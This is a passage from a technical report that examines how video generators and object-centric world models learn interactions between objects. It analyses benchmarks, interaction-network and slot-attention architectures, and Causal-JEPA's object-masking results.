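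The other reason comes from an audit in which Li and colleagues identified the first failure in each of 90 generated videos. In 84.4% of the videos, the first failure was an inconsistent scene or a missing expected event. The other 15.6% first failed at a later stage, such as how one event led to another. If a domino changes shape or never starts to fall, the video contains little evidence about how the generator handles the next domino.

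When the text given to the generators described the main chain of events, their average score on questions about those events rose from 0.193 to 0.325, but their overlap with the true videos in both place and time rose only from 0.043 to 0.067. Stretching and shifting the generated videos in time to fit the true ones raised the overlap to 0.104, so bad timing explains only part of the error.

### What-If World and CRONOS

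*What-If World* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2026) changes the text instead of the picture. Each of its 319 tests pairs one real frame, from a car or a robot arm, with two descriptions that differ in a single physical detail. For example, a car drives alongside a van and then either accelerates or brakes hard. Neither description mentions the result. The details cover six variables: friction, material, obstacles, where an action is applied, how strong it is, and when it happens.

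For each pair of videos, a vision-language model judged whether the actions differed as described, whether the motion diverged in a physically plausible way, whether the background stayed the same, and whether the final outcome differed as expected. Its judgments matched human labels 82% of the time, close to the 84% agreement between people. Of nine generators, Grok Imagine had the highest average score, 51.7%, and the four open models averaged about 28%.

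These averages overstate performance, because a generator that produced the same clean video for both descriptions would still score 25% by passing the background check and failing the other three. The outcome check alone is more informative. Grok Imagine passed it on 45.1% of pairs, and the open models on 11–17%. Across all the generators, the pass rate was 40.4% for the strength of an action, 15.5% for obstacles (the variable closest to the subject of this report), and 7.4% for the mass of an object.

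Cai and colleagues emphasise pairs in which each video looks fine by itself but the two don't differ as they should. In most of the failures, though, at least one video was already faulty, much as in CausalCascade. Only 314 of the roughly 2,900 pairs passed every check on the individual videos, and the outcome was wrong in just 8.3% of those.

*CRONOS* (Begiristain, Dünkel and Kortylewski, 2026) tests video generation models on falls, collisions and objects that pass behind others. It varies the camera's viewpoint, the surrounding scene, the type of object, and the object's colour or other surface features. The best model tested, MiniMax-H3, produced an acceptable video 36% of the time. Changing the viewpoint considerably changed the quality of the videos, even though it has no effect on the physics.

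These tests are closer to checking for irrelevant cues than for extrapolation, because none of them removes an object that should have influenced another. Begiristain and colleagues also compare video quality rather than motion. A model that made the same mistake in every version would count as consistent.

### What a test of the extrapolation shortcut would need

The table compares what the five benchmarks change and what information they give the model.

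| Benchmark | What changes | Information about the altered scene | Original outcome given? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRER (counterfactual questions) | An object is absent | A question about the original video | Yes |
| CoPhy | An object is absent or elsewhere | One frame | Yes |
| CausalCascade | An object's presence, position, size or mass | One frame and text | No |
| What-If World | One physical detail in the text | One frame and text | No |
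| CRONOS | Viewpoint, scene, object type or appearance | One frame or five, and text | No |

CausalCascade and What-If World start from a single frame, so the model has no past trajectory to extrapolate. Low scores can reflect a failure to respond to other objects, but they aren't evidence that the model relies on an object's past motion more than on the rest of the scene. The model never receives the outcome of the original episode, so both benchmarks pose intervention questions, although Li and colleagues call their variants counterfactual.

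A test for the shortcut would have to show the model some motion first. In the two-ball example, two clips could each show A rolling for half a second, with B ahead of A in one and off to the side in the other. A's past would be identical in both, so any correct difference between the forecasts would have to come from B's position. CRONOS already gives some models five frames, enough to reveal an object's direction and speed. Giving Cosmos3-Super five frames raised its success rate from 19% to 30%.

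Removing or altering an object must not contradict the motion already shown to the model. Collisions easily meet this requirement because object B doesn't affect object A before they touch. A magnet beside the track, however, would already have bent A's path, so deleting it from the whole clip would leave a curve with no visible cause. The designers would have to remove the magnet when the forecast begins and show its removal in the model's input.

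Each altered scene should also have one right answer, or a known set of them. If B's weight is hidden, a model that forecasts 0 m when B is 0.2 m ahead may still be modelling collisions correctly. The simplest solution is to give all the balls the same weight and show the model examples of how they collide. CRONOS instead compares each generated video with several plausible outcomes.

Clips of A rolling alone would help separate the shortcut from more basic failures. If a generator loses the ball or changes its shape when nothing is in the way, its clips with B are weak evidence of how it handles interactions. Testers could report results separately for generators and scenes that pass this check. They would need many clips, judging by how few pairs there were in What-If World in which both videos were sound.

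Video generators also produce a different video each time, even from the same input, so two clips may differ by chance rather than because of B. Testers would have to generate several videos of each scene, track the balls, and compare the average difference between scenes with the differences between repeated videos of the same scene. They could then calculate E from the balls' positions and check whether the forecasts cluster where constant velocity would put A.

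Such a test could show that a generator extrapolates, but not why. One possible cause is that collisions are rare in the training videos, but the developers of large generators seldom know how often they occur. To check this, the benchmark would have to include its own training sets, identical except for how often the balls collide.

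## Architectures with a separate pathway for interactions

A network that processes each object in isolation can only extrapolate that object's past motion, whatever its training data contains. Since 2016, researchers have designed networks with a separate pathway for one object's influence on another. The main designs can all represent the collision between balls A and B, but a trained network may still fail to predict it.

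### Summing the effects of pairs

The interaction network of Battaglia and colleagues, introduced near the start, has two steps:

e(j→i) = f_R(o_j, o_i, r)

o_i(t+1) = f_O( o_i(t), Σ e(j→i) )

Here e(j→i) is the effect of object j on object i, o is an object's state, r describes the relation between the two objects (how bouncy their collisions are, for example), and the sum runs over all the other objects. Both f_R and f_O are neural networks, and the same f_R handles every pair.

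Suppose A has just reached B at 1 m/s. For balls of equal mass, f_R could output the difference between their velocities, which is −1 m/s for B's effect on A and +1 m/s for A's effect on B. The distant ball C has no effect on either. Adding the effects gives A a new velocity of 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 and B a new velocity of 0 + 1 + 0 = 1 m/s. A moment earlier, when the balls weren't yet touching, every effect should have been zero. (In the real network, each effect is a list of 50 learned numbers instead of a velocity.)

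Battaglia and colleagues compared the full network with a constant-velocity prediction, a version of the network with all effects set to zero, and an ordinary neural network that received the same information as one long list. The table gives the mean squared error of the predicted velocities.

| System | Constant velocity | Ordinary network | Effects set to zero | Full interaction network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
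| Bodies attracting one another by gravity | 82 | 79 | 76 | 0.25 |
| Bouncing balls | 0.074 | 0.072 | 0.074 | 0.0020 |
| String of masses falling on an obstacle | 0.018 | 0.016 | 0.017 | 0.0011 |

On the bouncing balls, the full network has a skill of 97% against constant velocity, although collisions were rare. The version without effects has a skill of zero, as expected. The ordinary network also failed, even though its input contained everything it needed. Rare collisions can't fully explain this, because it also failed on the gravity task, where the bodies influence one another all the time. It had to learn which entries in the input list belonged together, and it had to learn each pair's interaction separately. In the interaction network, a collision between any two of the six balls trains the same f_R, so what it learns from one of the 15 pairs applies to all of them.

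The shared function also helps when the number of objects changes. A network trained on six balls had an error of 0.0040 on scenes with nine. That is about twice the error of a network trained on nine balls, but a twentieth of the error from assuming constant velocity.

Easy test scenes can hide the benefit of modelling interactions. *Object-centric Forward Modeling for Model Predictive Control* (2019) uses an interaction network to plan how a robot pushes blocks. In simulated scenes with only small movements, both the model and a baseline made reasonable predictions.

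### Attention between object slots

Interaction networks need the objects' states as input. Wu, Dvornik and colleagues (2022), in *SlotFormer*, start from video instead. A separate model converts each frame into object slots, and a transformer predicts the next set:

s_i(t+1) = s_i(t) + F(all slots from the last T frames)

Each layer of F updates slot i by attention, the weighted average described earlier:

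h_i = Σ a_ij v_j, with a_ij = exp(q_i·k_j / √d) / Σ exp(q_i·k_m / √d)

The vectors q, k and v are learned transformations of the slots, and d is the dimension of q and k. The sums run over every object at every time step. The weight a_ij is large when q_i and k_j match well.

Suppose the frames are a tenth of a second apart and A has just reached B. A's last two positions are 0.4 and 0.5 m, and B is at 0.5 m, ignoring the balls' width. If A's slot uses both its own past and B's slot, F can detect the contact and output no movement, so the forecast correctly keeps A at 0.5 m. If A's slot uses only its own past, F can still compute the last step of 0.1 m and repeat it, so the forecast is 0.6 m. The same equations can therefore express either the collision or the extrapolation shortcut.

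OCVP, the model of Villar-Corrales and colleagues, handles these two sources of information in separate steps, called temporal and relational attention. With three balls and six frames, A's latest slot draws on all 18 slots at once in SlotFormer. In OCVP, it draws on A's own six slots in the temporal step and on the latest frame's three slots in the relational step. For the collision, the temporal step can supply A's velocity and the relational step its contact with B. One version of OCVP alternates the two steps, and another runs them in parallel and adds the results.

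Wu and colleagues presented joint processing as an improvement over earlier models that used separate networks for interactions and for change over time. The video results are inconclusive. On scenes where a moving ball hits stationary objects, the alternating version of OCVP scored 33.10 decibels for image accuracy, against 32.89 for a transformer that processes everything jointly, or about 5% less squared error per pixel. On a dataset with more complex collisions, the difference was 0.02 decibels. Separation looks more useful in a later comparison by Nam and colleagues, where OCVP got 56% of CLEVRER's counterfactual questions fully right and SlotFormer got 47%.

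Neither paper's main ablation study removes the attention between objects. Wu and colleagues varied the length of the history window, the number of layers and the training procedure, and Villar-Corrales and colleagues tested similar choices. Adding SlotFormer's forecasts to ALOE, the question-answering network, raised the share of CLEVRER's predictive questions answered fully correctly from 87.3% to 93.3%. This is indirect evidence that SlotFormer predicts some collisions, though some of the six-point gain could come from better forecasts of free motion.

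### Choosing which objects interact

Ordinary attention gives every object at least a little weight, so irrelevant objects can affect the forecast. SPARTAN, the model of Lei and colleagues, adds a switch g_ij to each connection:

g_ij = 1 with probability σ(q_i·k_j), otherwise 0

h_i = Σ g_ij a_ij v_j

The function σ converts the match between q_i and k_j into a probability. The switch is on 95% of the time if the match is 3 and 5% of the time if it is −3. When A reaches B, the match between them should be high, so that B's information reaches A and the model predicts that A stops. The match between A and C should be low.

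During training, the network pays a penalty λ for each connection that is on. Information can also travel indirectly, from C to B in one layer and from B to A in the next, so Lei and colleagues count paths instead of single connections. If G₁ and G₂ are tables of the switches in two layers, and Id is the identity matrix, which represents each object keeping its own information, the paths are

(G₂ + Id)(G₁ + Id) = G₂G₁ + G₂ + G₁ + Id

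The term G₂G₁ counts the indirect paths.

Lei and colleagues compared SPARTAN with an ordinary transformer on a modified game of Pong, CREATE (simulated scenes with balls, walls, ladders and cannons), and Waymo traffic recordings. A "wrong connection" is one that the model adds or misses relative to the simulator's true interactions or, for traffic, human labels.

| Test | Prediction error, SPARTAN | Prediction error, transformer | Wrong connections, SPARTAN | Wrong connections, transformer |
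|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 8.60 | 8.83 | 1.51 | 6.37 |
| CREATE | 246.6 | 265.5 | 1.17 | 6.29 |
| Traffic | 0.52 | 0.51 | 6.84 | 10.6 |

SPARTAN and the transformer are about equally accurate, but SPARTAN's connections are much closer to the true ones. Deleting irrelevant objects changed the transformer's error by 138% on average in CREATE and by 33% in traffic. SPARTAN's error changed considerably less in both, and in traffic it also changed less than the 22% that Roelofs and colleagues achieved by deleting road users during training.

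Feng, Lippe and Magliacane (2025), in *Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, build the division into the update itself:

d_i(t+1) = f_self(d_i, c_i, a) + Σ f_inter(d_i, d_j, c_j)

Here d stands for properties that change, such as velocity, c for constant ones, such as mass, and a for the robot's action. The sum includes only the objects the model infers are interacting with i at that moment. Before A hits B, the sum is empty, so f_self alone determines A's motion. When A hits B, f_self gives 1 m/s and f_inter gives −1 m/s, so A stops.

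One of the methods they use to decide which objects interact is to compare the model's forecasts with and without object j. It computes the average of

log [ p(next state of i | all objects) / p(next state of i | all objects except j) ]

and infers an interaction if the result exceeds a threshold. This is the conditional mutual information from earlier, applied to one neighbour at a time, and it depends on the model having learned the interaction already. If the model ignores j, the ratio is always 1 and the test finds nothing. Averaging is also risky when contacts are rare. In the two-ball example, the average over all cases is 0.17 with natural logarithms if collisions occur 4% of the time, and 0.026 if they occur 0.4% of the time. A threshold of 0.05, which Feng and colleagues used in most environments, would keep the first and discard the second if the average covered all cases.

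### Why the pathway can stay unused

None of these architectures changes what the loss rewards. In the two-ball example, taking B into account still lowers the mean squared error by only 0.0096 m², whether the information arrives through f_R, attention or a switch. An interaction network can output zero for every effect, and relational attention can give most of its weight to the object's own slot. Villar-Corrales and colleagues saw nearly this with a stationary cube, whose relational attention was divided between the cube and the background. That is reasonable for an object that nothing is touching, but it shows that the mechanism doesn't force a slot to use other objects.

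The best evidence that this happens in practice is the earlier result for Trajectron++, which has a separate encoder for interactions but made clear use of neighbours only in basketball. Nam and colleagues provide further evidence from a network with object slots, which answered counterfactual questions much better after they changed only its training objective.

Nam and colleagues also cite Villar-Corrales and colleagues and Lei and colleagues for the claim that models easily fall back on self-dynamics, but neither paper demonstrates this. Villar-Corrales and colleagues don't test for it, and Lei and colleagues study the opposite problem, transformers that connect too many objects. Their results support the other claim in Nam and colleagues' sentence, that models exploit incidental correlations.

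A penalty on connections could make extrapolation more likely. Lei and colleagues found that if the penalty's weight, λ, was too high, the network ended up with no connections. They therefore minimise the number of connections while keeping the average loss within a limit, which they set to the loss of a fully connected model. Training focuses on accuracy until the loss falls below this limit, then removes connections.

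This safeguard is sensible but has two weaknesses when interactions are rare. First, if the fully connected model has itself learned the extrapolation shortcut, its loss in the two-ball example is 0.0096 m², and a network with no connections meets the limit. Second, the limit applies to the average loss, so a small improvement on free motion can offset missed collisions. A network whose loss on free motion is 0.001 m² lower could ignore collisions that occur in 0.4% of cases and still meet the limit.

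Rarity alone doesn't make the penalty on an interaction outweigh its benefit, however. A connection from B to A that switches on only in collisions adds an average penalty of 0.04λ and reduces the average error by 0.0096 m², so it lowers the total loss if λ is below 0.24 m². If collisions are ten times rarer, the penalty and the reduction in error both fall about tenfold, and the limit on λ barely changes. For a connection that is always on, the same change lowers the limit from 0.0096 to 0.001 m². The risk that the connection closes is therefore greatest early in training, before the network can tell when a collision is about to happen. Closing it then also cuts off the information that the network would need to learn about collisions.

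Counting wrong connections might not reveal such pruning. A model with no connections makes one error for each true interaction, so it makes few errors in scenes with few contacts. Reporting how many true contacts a model misses would be more informative.

### When separating interactions helps

Many physical interactions are sparse and local, meaning that few objects affect one another at any moment and those that do are usually close together. An architecture that reflects this has less to learn, and there is good evidence that it helps.

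Feng and colleagues tested their model on simulated household tasks in which a robot moves objects into a basket. Its success rate was 81%, or 70% with more objects and new combinations. When they connected every object to every other at all times, these rates fell to 63% and 52%. They label this ablation "w/o interaction", but this version can still represent interactions, so the drop measures the value of selecting the right ones.

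In another test, they trained models on scenes with three objects and tested them with more.

| Model | 3 objects | 6 objects | 8 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues' model | 93% | 81% | 70% |
| EIT, which also represents separate objects | 94% | 77% | 62% |
| TD-MPC2 | 97% | 62% | 53% |
| DreamerV3 | 96% | 54% | 44% |

The advantage appears only under distribution shift. Much of it seems to come from representing separate objects, because EIT also does much better than the last two models. Lei and colleagues found a related benefit when they changed the physics, for example by switching off gravity. After five examples of the new conditions, SPARTAN predicted more accurately than the other models they tested, including in scenes with new numbers of objects.

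Average error on familiar scenes can understate such benefits. *Learning Local Causal World Models with State Space Models and Attention* (2025) reports that removing the sparsity penalty from its model raised the prediction error by 19%, while the number of wrong connections rose from 1.41 to 16.40 because the model connected every pair of objects. The penalty wasn't sufficient by itself, since a transformer trained with it still had 11.15 wrong connections.

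Whether a sparsity penalty helps also depends on the system. *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (2024) tested one on randomly generated systems. The penalty helped except when about 90% of the possible connections were real, in which case it had no effect or was slightly harmful. Battaglia and colleagues' gravity simulations are denser still, because every body attracts every other. The team penalised the size of the effects instead of the number of connections, which improved generalisation to new numbers of objects.

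### Training on more contacts

Developers can also give contacts more weight in training, so that using the pathway reduces the loss more. Robotics researchers have had to do this because their recordings often contain few contacts. In *Move, don't think* (2026), which trains a robot to avoid collisions, contact labels were initially too sparse to train the world model effectively. Adding frames after the first contact let the training windows include the moments before it. *DeltaWorld* (2026), a simulator for robot manipulation, gives more training weight to the regions where the robot and an object interact. Removing this weighting made its predictions worse on all the reported measures.

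Feng and colleagues' results also suggest that the data matters about as much as the architecture. When they trained their world model on random robot actions instead of a trained controller's, its success rate fell from 81% to 64%, nearly as large a drop as connecting every object caused. A robot moving at random probably touches few objects, although its recordings also contain fewer examples of useful behaviour.

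*Learning Object Manipulation from Scratch via Contrastive Interaction* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to choose examples close to contact. Its analysis shows that the error in estimating an interaction's effect becomes large when few training examples cover the moment of contact. Later motion can amplify or distort that error. Its method therefore samples more examples around interactions and favours outcomes soon after them.

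Contacts are harder to find when they aren't labelled. *Granger Causal Interaction Skill Chains* (2023) trains one model to predict an object without information about the other object and a second to predict it using both, then trains the second more often on cases the first predicts badly. This also selects cases where the errors come from noise or a third object, and the paper warns that a larger model may memorise these cases and falsely indicate interactions.

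Extra contacts in the training data can also make a predictor predict too many collisions in ordinary use. Measurements of this effect in motion predictors are scarce, but the two-ball example shows how it arises. Suppose B is near the edge of A's path, and the predictor can't determine whether they will touch. In ordinary scenes like this one, they touch 10% of the time. A developer raises the share of collisions in the training data from 4% to 50% by repeating the recordings that contain one. This multiplies the odds of a collision by 24 in every kind of scene. Here the odds rise from 1:9 to 24:9, so the predictor learns to assign a collision a 73% probability. Its average log loss on ordinary scenes like this one rises from 0.47 to 1.73 bits.

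The developer can avoid this by choosing scenes based on what is visible before the forecast begins. Adding scenes with B near A's path, whether or not the balls touch, leaves the 10% figure unchanged. A predictor that uses B's position then stays calibrated, but one that ignores B still predicts too many collisions.

If the developer has already repeated the collisions, they can correct the forecasts by dividing the predicted odds by 24 or by giving each repeated collision a smaller weight in the loss. The smaller weight restores calibration but also the original, small reward for using B, although training batches without any collisions become much rarer. Neither correction adds new kinds of collision, so a large network could still memorise the ones in its training data.

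## Hiding objects, or changing what happens, during training

Adding contacts between objects to a training set makes the other objects more useful for prediction, but extrapolation is still the best strategy whenever an object's past is visible and nothing is in its way. Researchers have also changed the training task. Some hide an object's past motion, which leaves little to extrapolate. Others run a simulation twice from the same moment with different actions and train the predictor on the difference between the outcomes.

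### How Causal-JEPA works

Causal-JEPA, which Nam and colleagues presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, hides past observations of objects during training. "JEPA" stands for joint-embedding predictive architecture, a type of network that predicts a learned representation of whatever is missing from its input, rather than the missing pixels.

A separately trained encoder converts each video frame into object slots. Nam and colleagues freeze this encoder, so training the predictor can't change what the slots represent. On CLEVRER's videos of colliding objects, the predictor receives seven slots for each of six frames, which span about 0.4 seconds. It outputs the slots for ten frames covering the next 0.8 seconds.

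In each training example, some objects are chosen at random, and a placeholder replaces every slot in their history except the earliest:

z̃_i(τ) = φ(z_i(t₀)) + e(τ)

Here z_i(t₀) is object i's slot in the first frame, φ is a learned linear map, and e(τ) indicates the time step. The first-frame slot has to stay because slots have no fixed order, so nothing else identifies which object the network should fill in.

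The predictor is a transformer that processes all the frames together and outputs the hidden past and the future at once. Its loss is

Σ ‖ẑ_i(τ) − z_i(τ)‖² over the hidden past slots + Σ ‖ẑ_i(τ) − z_i(τ)‖² over all future slots

If no objects are hidden, only the future part remains. Nam and colleagues use that version as their main comparison because it is otherwise the same. The trained model always receives the full history when it forecasts.

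Suppose A hits B during a one-second history window, and training hides A's past except for its first position. B sits still half a metre ahead for half a second and then rolls away at 1 m/s. A must therefore have covered half a metre in half a second and stopped, so B's path determines every hidden position of A. A constant-velocity rule can't replace this reasoning because it needs two positions of A and has only one. (A real slot may reveal a little more than position. Video encoders compute each frame's slots starting from those of the previous frame, so the first slot could contain some information about speed.)

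### When hiding the past makes other objects more useful

Hiding A's past doesn't make collisions more common. Suppose A's speed is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1.2 m/s, B lies 0.5 m ahead in 4% of cases, and the model must fill in A's hidden position after one second. If B is absent, the best guess is 1 m, with a squared error of 0.04 m². If B is present, A stops at 0.5 m at either speed.

| Predictor | Mean squared error, A's past visible | Mean squared error, A's past hidden |
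|---|---|---|
| Ignores B | 0.0111 m² | 0.0480 m² |
| Uses B | 0 | 0.0384 m² |
| Reward for using B | 0.0111 m² | 0.0096 m² |

The "visible" column is for forecasting the same position from A's earlier motion. In this example, hiding the past slightly reduces the benefit of using B and adds a large error that no predictor can remove. B's motion after the collision also reveals how fast A was going, which helps predict A's earlier positions, but again only in the 4% of cases with a collision.

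Hiding an object's past has a much larger effect when that past already shows how other objects influence it. In the earlier example of two species, the first population's history already determined the second population, so knowing the second didn't help predict the first. It becomes useful if training hides that history. The same applies to balls joined by springs and to planets, because other bodies constantly affect their motion.

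CLEVRER is also a favourable case because collisions are built into every scene. According to *CLEVRER*, the generator starts with one moving object and then repeatedly adds another, choosing its position and velocity so that it will hit one already there. The other objects therefore give information about a hidden one far more often than in ordinary traffic.

### What the theorem proves

Nam and colleagues support the method with a theorem. Let X be everything the predictor still receives when object i's past is hidden, including the other objects' slots, i's first slot and any robot actions. The "influence neighbourhood" N is the smallest part of X that predicts the hidden state z_i as well as all of X does. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is then

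E[z_i | X] = E[z_i | N]

and the theorem concludes that a predictor that ignores information in N can't reach the lowest possible history loss.

The equation is a standard fact about squared error, and the conclusion is nearly right. However, N is defined by the whole probability distribution of z_i, while the prediction that minimizes squared error depends only on the distribution's mean. Suppose a fan beside the table blows the ball left or right with equal probability. Turning the fan on spreads out the ball's possible positions but doesn't change their average, so a predictor can ignore the fan without increasing its expected squared error.

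A more serious limitation is that N may contain no object other than A. If A rolls freely and nothing else in the scene indicates its speed, N contains only A's first slot, and ignoring the other objects is optimal even when A's past is hidden.

N can also include objects that don't cause the motion being predicted. In the example above, B's path reveals A's because A hit B. The network can use B's path because the transformer has access to later frames when it fills in earlier ones. CLEVRER's scenes may contain an even weaker clue, since the generator aims objects at one another and one object's path could indicate where another is coming from before they touch. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that N can include such variables, and they use "causal" to mean that the past predicts the future in a stable way, not that the model identifies true causes.

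The theorem's most important limitation is that it covers filling in a hidden past, whereas the trained model forecasts from a visible one. When an object's past is visible, the benefit of using the surroundings is still I(Y; S | H), as it is without masking. A network could learn to use the other objects when it receives placeholders and to extrapolate when it doesn't. Because the same weights handle both tasks, what it learns on one may well carry over to the other, but only experiments can show whether it does. The same question remains open for ChauffeurNet's dropout of past motion.

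### Results on CLEVRER

Nam and colleagues had the predictor continue each 128-frame video to frame 160, then trained ALOE, the question-answering network, on the resulting slots. The table gives the share of questions answered fully correctly with each of two encoders. VideoSAUR builds its slots from the features of a large pretrained vision model, and SAVi is trained to reconstruct the video frames.

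| Objects hidden in training | VideoSAUR, counterfactual | VideoSAUR, predictive | SAVi, counterfactual | SAVi, predictive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.68% | 75.04% | 41.10% | 70.51% |
| 1 | 49.67% | 78.58% | 43.13% | 70.19% |
| 2 | 50.25% | 79.56% | 60.19% | 77.25% |
| 3 | 63.60% | 83.86% | 43.77% | 67.18% |
| 4 | 68.81% | 86.93% | 34.06% | 59.89% |

With VideoSAUR slots, hiding more objects helped at every step, and the counterfactual score rose by 21 percentage points in total. With SAVi slots, the score peaked at two hidden objects and then fell below that of the unmasked model. Nam and colleagues attribute the difference to the quality of the slots.

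They also compare the SAVi version with SlotFormer, which scored 47.29% on counterfactual questions, and with OCVP-Seq, the version of OCVP that alternates its two attention steps, which scored 56.06%. Causal-JEPA scored higher, at 60.19%, but that is the best of four settings as measured on the same questions, and the other three scored lower than both SlotFormer and OCVP-Seq. Causal-JEPA does have the advantage of not needing to reconstruct images during training. When the image reconstruction loss was removed, SlotFormer's score fell to 11.10%, about the level of random guessing, and OCVP-Seq's fell to 43.00%.

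The counterfactual scores are harder to interpret. Causal-JEPA continues the original episode and never simulates the scene with an object removed, so ALOE must infer from this what would have been different. A higher score therefore means that the slots became more useful to ALOE, which could be because they capture interactions better or for some other reason.

With VideoSAUR slots, masking removed 52% of the errors on explanatory questions, 48% on predictive ones and 40% on counterfactual ones. Explanatory questions are about what caused an event in the recorded video, so they don't require a forecast. Nam and colleagues argue that masking specifically strengthens counterfactual reasoning, because the gain in percentage points was largest there, but counterfactual questions also had the most room for improvement.

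The unmasked VideoSAUR model scored well below the simple collision-log program described earlier on counterfactual questions. The best masked model scored 9 points above the program on those questions and 17 points above it on predictive ones. The program had exact annotations and the model had only video, so this is fairly good evidence that the masked model predicts some interactions. ALOE's original score, with a different encoder, was about 7 points higher than the best masked model's on counterfactual questions and about the same on predictive ones.

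### Hiding whole objects or random slots

If masking works because it prevents extrapolation, hiding an object's entire past, as the training does, should work better than hiding only parts of it. Nam and colleagues tested this in an appendix by hiding the same share of slots in two other ways. Token masking hides individual slots at random, and tube masking hides contiguous blocks of them. Both can leave an object visible in some frames, so the network can fill the gaps by interpolating the object's own motion. The table gives the counterfactual scores with VideoSAUR slots.

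| Share of slots hidden | Whole objects | Random slots | Contiguous blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 49.67% | 56.92% | 57.83% |
| 28% | 50.25% | 65.82% | 61.71% |
| 42% | 63.60% | 51.08% | 67.21% |
| 56% | 68.81% | 68.88% | 69.81% |

Hiding whole objects was not the best strategy in any row. At a masking rate of 56%, the three strategies performed about equally well, even though random masking would leave at least two of an object's six slots visible about 80% of the time, which is enough to estimate its velocity. Most of the gain on counterfactual questions therefore seems to come from something all three strategies share. It could be a general benefit of training on incomplete input, which makes it harder for a network to rely on any single slot.

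Results on the predictive questions, which are closer to forecasting, give some support to whole-object masking. At a masking share of 56%, it scored 86.93%, against 82.20% for masking random slots and 82.88% for masking contiguous blocks. Nam and colleagues also argue that whole-object masking gives steadier improvements as the share increases. In this table, that is true compared with random slots but not with contiguous blocks.

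### Planning in Push-T

In Push-T, a simulated robot pushes a T-shaped block to a target position. A planner tries many sequences of actions in the world model, keeps those whose predicted outcomes are closest to the goal, and refines them. Contact matters because the robot can only move the block by touching it.

| Model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| DINO-WM, which represents each frame as 196 image patches | 91.33% |
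| Slots, nothing hidden | 76.00% |
| Slots, one object hidden | 88.67% |
| Slots, two objects hidden | 82.67% |
| Slots, same share as one object, random slots | 84.67% |
| Slots, same share as one object, contiguous blocks | 55.33% |

These percentages are consistent with 150 test episodes. If so, hiding one object led to 19 more successes than hiding nothing, which is unlikely to be chance, while DINO-WM succeeded in only four more episodes than the masked model. Causal-JEPA's input for each frame is about 1% the size of DINO-WM's, and its planning was more than eight times as fast.

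Random masking again accounts for about 9 of the 13 percentage points of improvement. Hiding contiguous blocks hurt performance badly, and when Nam and colleagues doubled the share hidden that way, the success rate fell to 5.33%. It's unclear why this strategy failed so badly here after doing so well on CLEVRER. One reason may be that Push-T's history has only three frames, so a contiguous block can remove much of what the network needs.

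Neither experiment deletes or moves an object to check whether the forecasts for the others change correctly. Nam and colleagues come closest with a few scenes from PHYRE, a set of two-dimensional physics puzzles. In the examples they show, the masked model forecasts the results of collisions more plausibly than the unmasked model, and its attention focuses more on the objects involved. This is weak evidence because it relies on selected examples and attention patterns.

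### When slots don't correspond to objects

Hiding a slot hides an object only if that slot contains all the information about the object. If several slots share an object, the network can fill in the hidden slot from the others, which brings back a form of extrapolation from the object's own motion.

*HCLSM* (Jaber and Jaber, 2026) reports this problem when slots and a predictor were trained together on videos of a robot doing the Push-T task. If the prediction loss was active from the start, all 32 slots encoded the scene jointly and none specialised in an object. This encoding was easier to predict, with a loss of 0.002, than the one learned when the slots were first trained to reconstruct separate parts of the image, which had a loss of 0.008. Low prediction error was again a poor guide to whether the model had learned the intended structure. Even with the extra training stage, each of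 the three objects was spread over about ten slots. The study is small, since only two of four training runs finished without numerical failure.

Causal-JEPA avoids part of this problem by freezing the encoder and using only one more slot than the maximum number of objects. But a frozen encoder can still divide a scene badly. Resani and Shi tried to match VideoSAUR and SAVi slots to the objects named in CLEVRER's questions and found an overlap of at most 0.075, where 1 would be perfect. This doesn't prove that the slots mix several objects, because a blurry slot might still follow just one. On Push-T, Resani and Shi could read the block's position from Causal-JEPA's slots to within about 5 pixels, compared with 113 for a trivial guess, so those slots do contain the relevant physical information.

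Slots also have to follow the same object over time. If a slot switches from object A to object B halfway through the history, the network receives A's first slot but has to output B's later ones. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (2026) builds on Causal-JEPA but replaces VideoSAUR with an encoder that keeps each slot on the same object more consistently. Its default model omits masking.

Training slots and dynamics together can work for control. Donninelli and Panizon (2026) did this in *GOLeWM* without reconstruction or a pretrained encoder, and their model averaged a 92.9% success rate on four control tasks, compared with 84.8% for DINO-WM. But a high success rate doesn't establish that each slot contains one object, so masking a slot in such a model might not have the intended effect.

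### Hiding the regions where motion changes

Masking can also work without slots. *Entity-Centric World Models* (Paidi, 2026) introduced IA-JEPA, which divides the video into small patches and hides the 40% where the rate at which brightness changes is itself changing fastest. Collisions change motion suddenly, so this is meant to train the network more on predicting them.

However, a pixel's brightness can accelerate even when the object crossing it moves at constant speed. When the edge of a dark ball passes over a white pixel, the pixel's brightness drops suddenly and then stays low, which produces a large second difference. The method therefore hides moving objects in general, not only colliding ones. Paidi acknowledges that it can respond to speed and texture, and that it fails when the camera moves.

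IA-JEPA answered 14.26% of CLEVRER's causal questions (explanatory, predictive and counterfactual) correctly, compared with 3.22% for a version trained with random patch masking and 4.03% for one that hid random objects. Paidi gives the chance level as 6.25%, which assumes that every question has four options. Predictive questions have only two, so guessing gets about a quarter of them right. The table compares IA-JEPA with two baselines from *CLEVRER* that don't use the video.

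| Questions | IA-JEPA | Random guessing | Network that receives only the question text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 34.57% | 29.2% | 34.7% |
| Explanatory | 14.60% | 8.1% | 13.6% |
| Predictive | 22.32% | 25.5% | 23.2% |
| Counterfactual | 4.03% | 10.3% | 3.1% |

IA-JEPA scores within about one percentage point of the text-only network on every type of question. On counterfactual questions, the type most relevant here, it scored below chance, even by Paidi's own figure. There is therefore no good reason to think its answers depend on what happens in the video. The overall score is also hard to reconcile with the scores for each question type, which would average about 11.3% when weighted by CLEVRER's mix of questions, slightly below random guessing.

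The comparison with the other masking methods may not be fair either. Paidi trained IA-JEPA in three stages of 100 epochs (passes through the data) each, first with patch masking, then object masking, then acceleration-based masking. Paidi doesn't say that the baselines were also trained for 300 epochs, and labels the object-masking version "Stage 1", which suggests that the baselines may be earlier checkpoints of the same model.

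A simpler test gave better results. A classifier using IA-JEPA's features correctly identified whether a clip contained a collision 82.1% of the time, compared with 51.4% for patch masking and 64.7% for object masking. IA-JEPA's features seem to contain more information about motion. But clips with collisions may also contain more movement overall, and the possible difference in training time also affects this comparison.

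### Training on the difference between two futures

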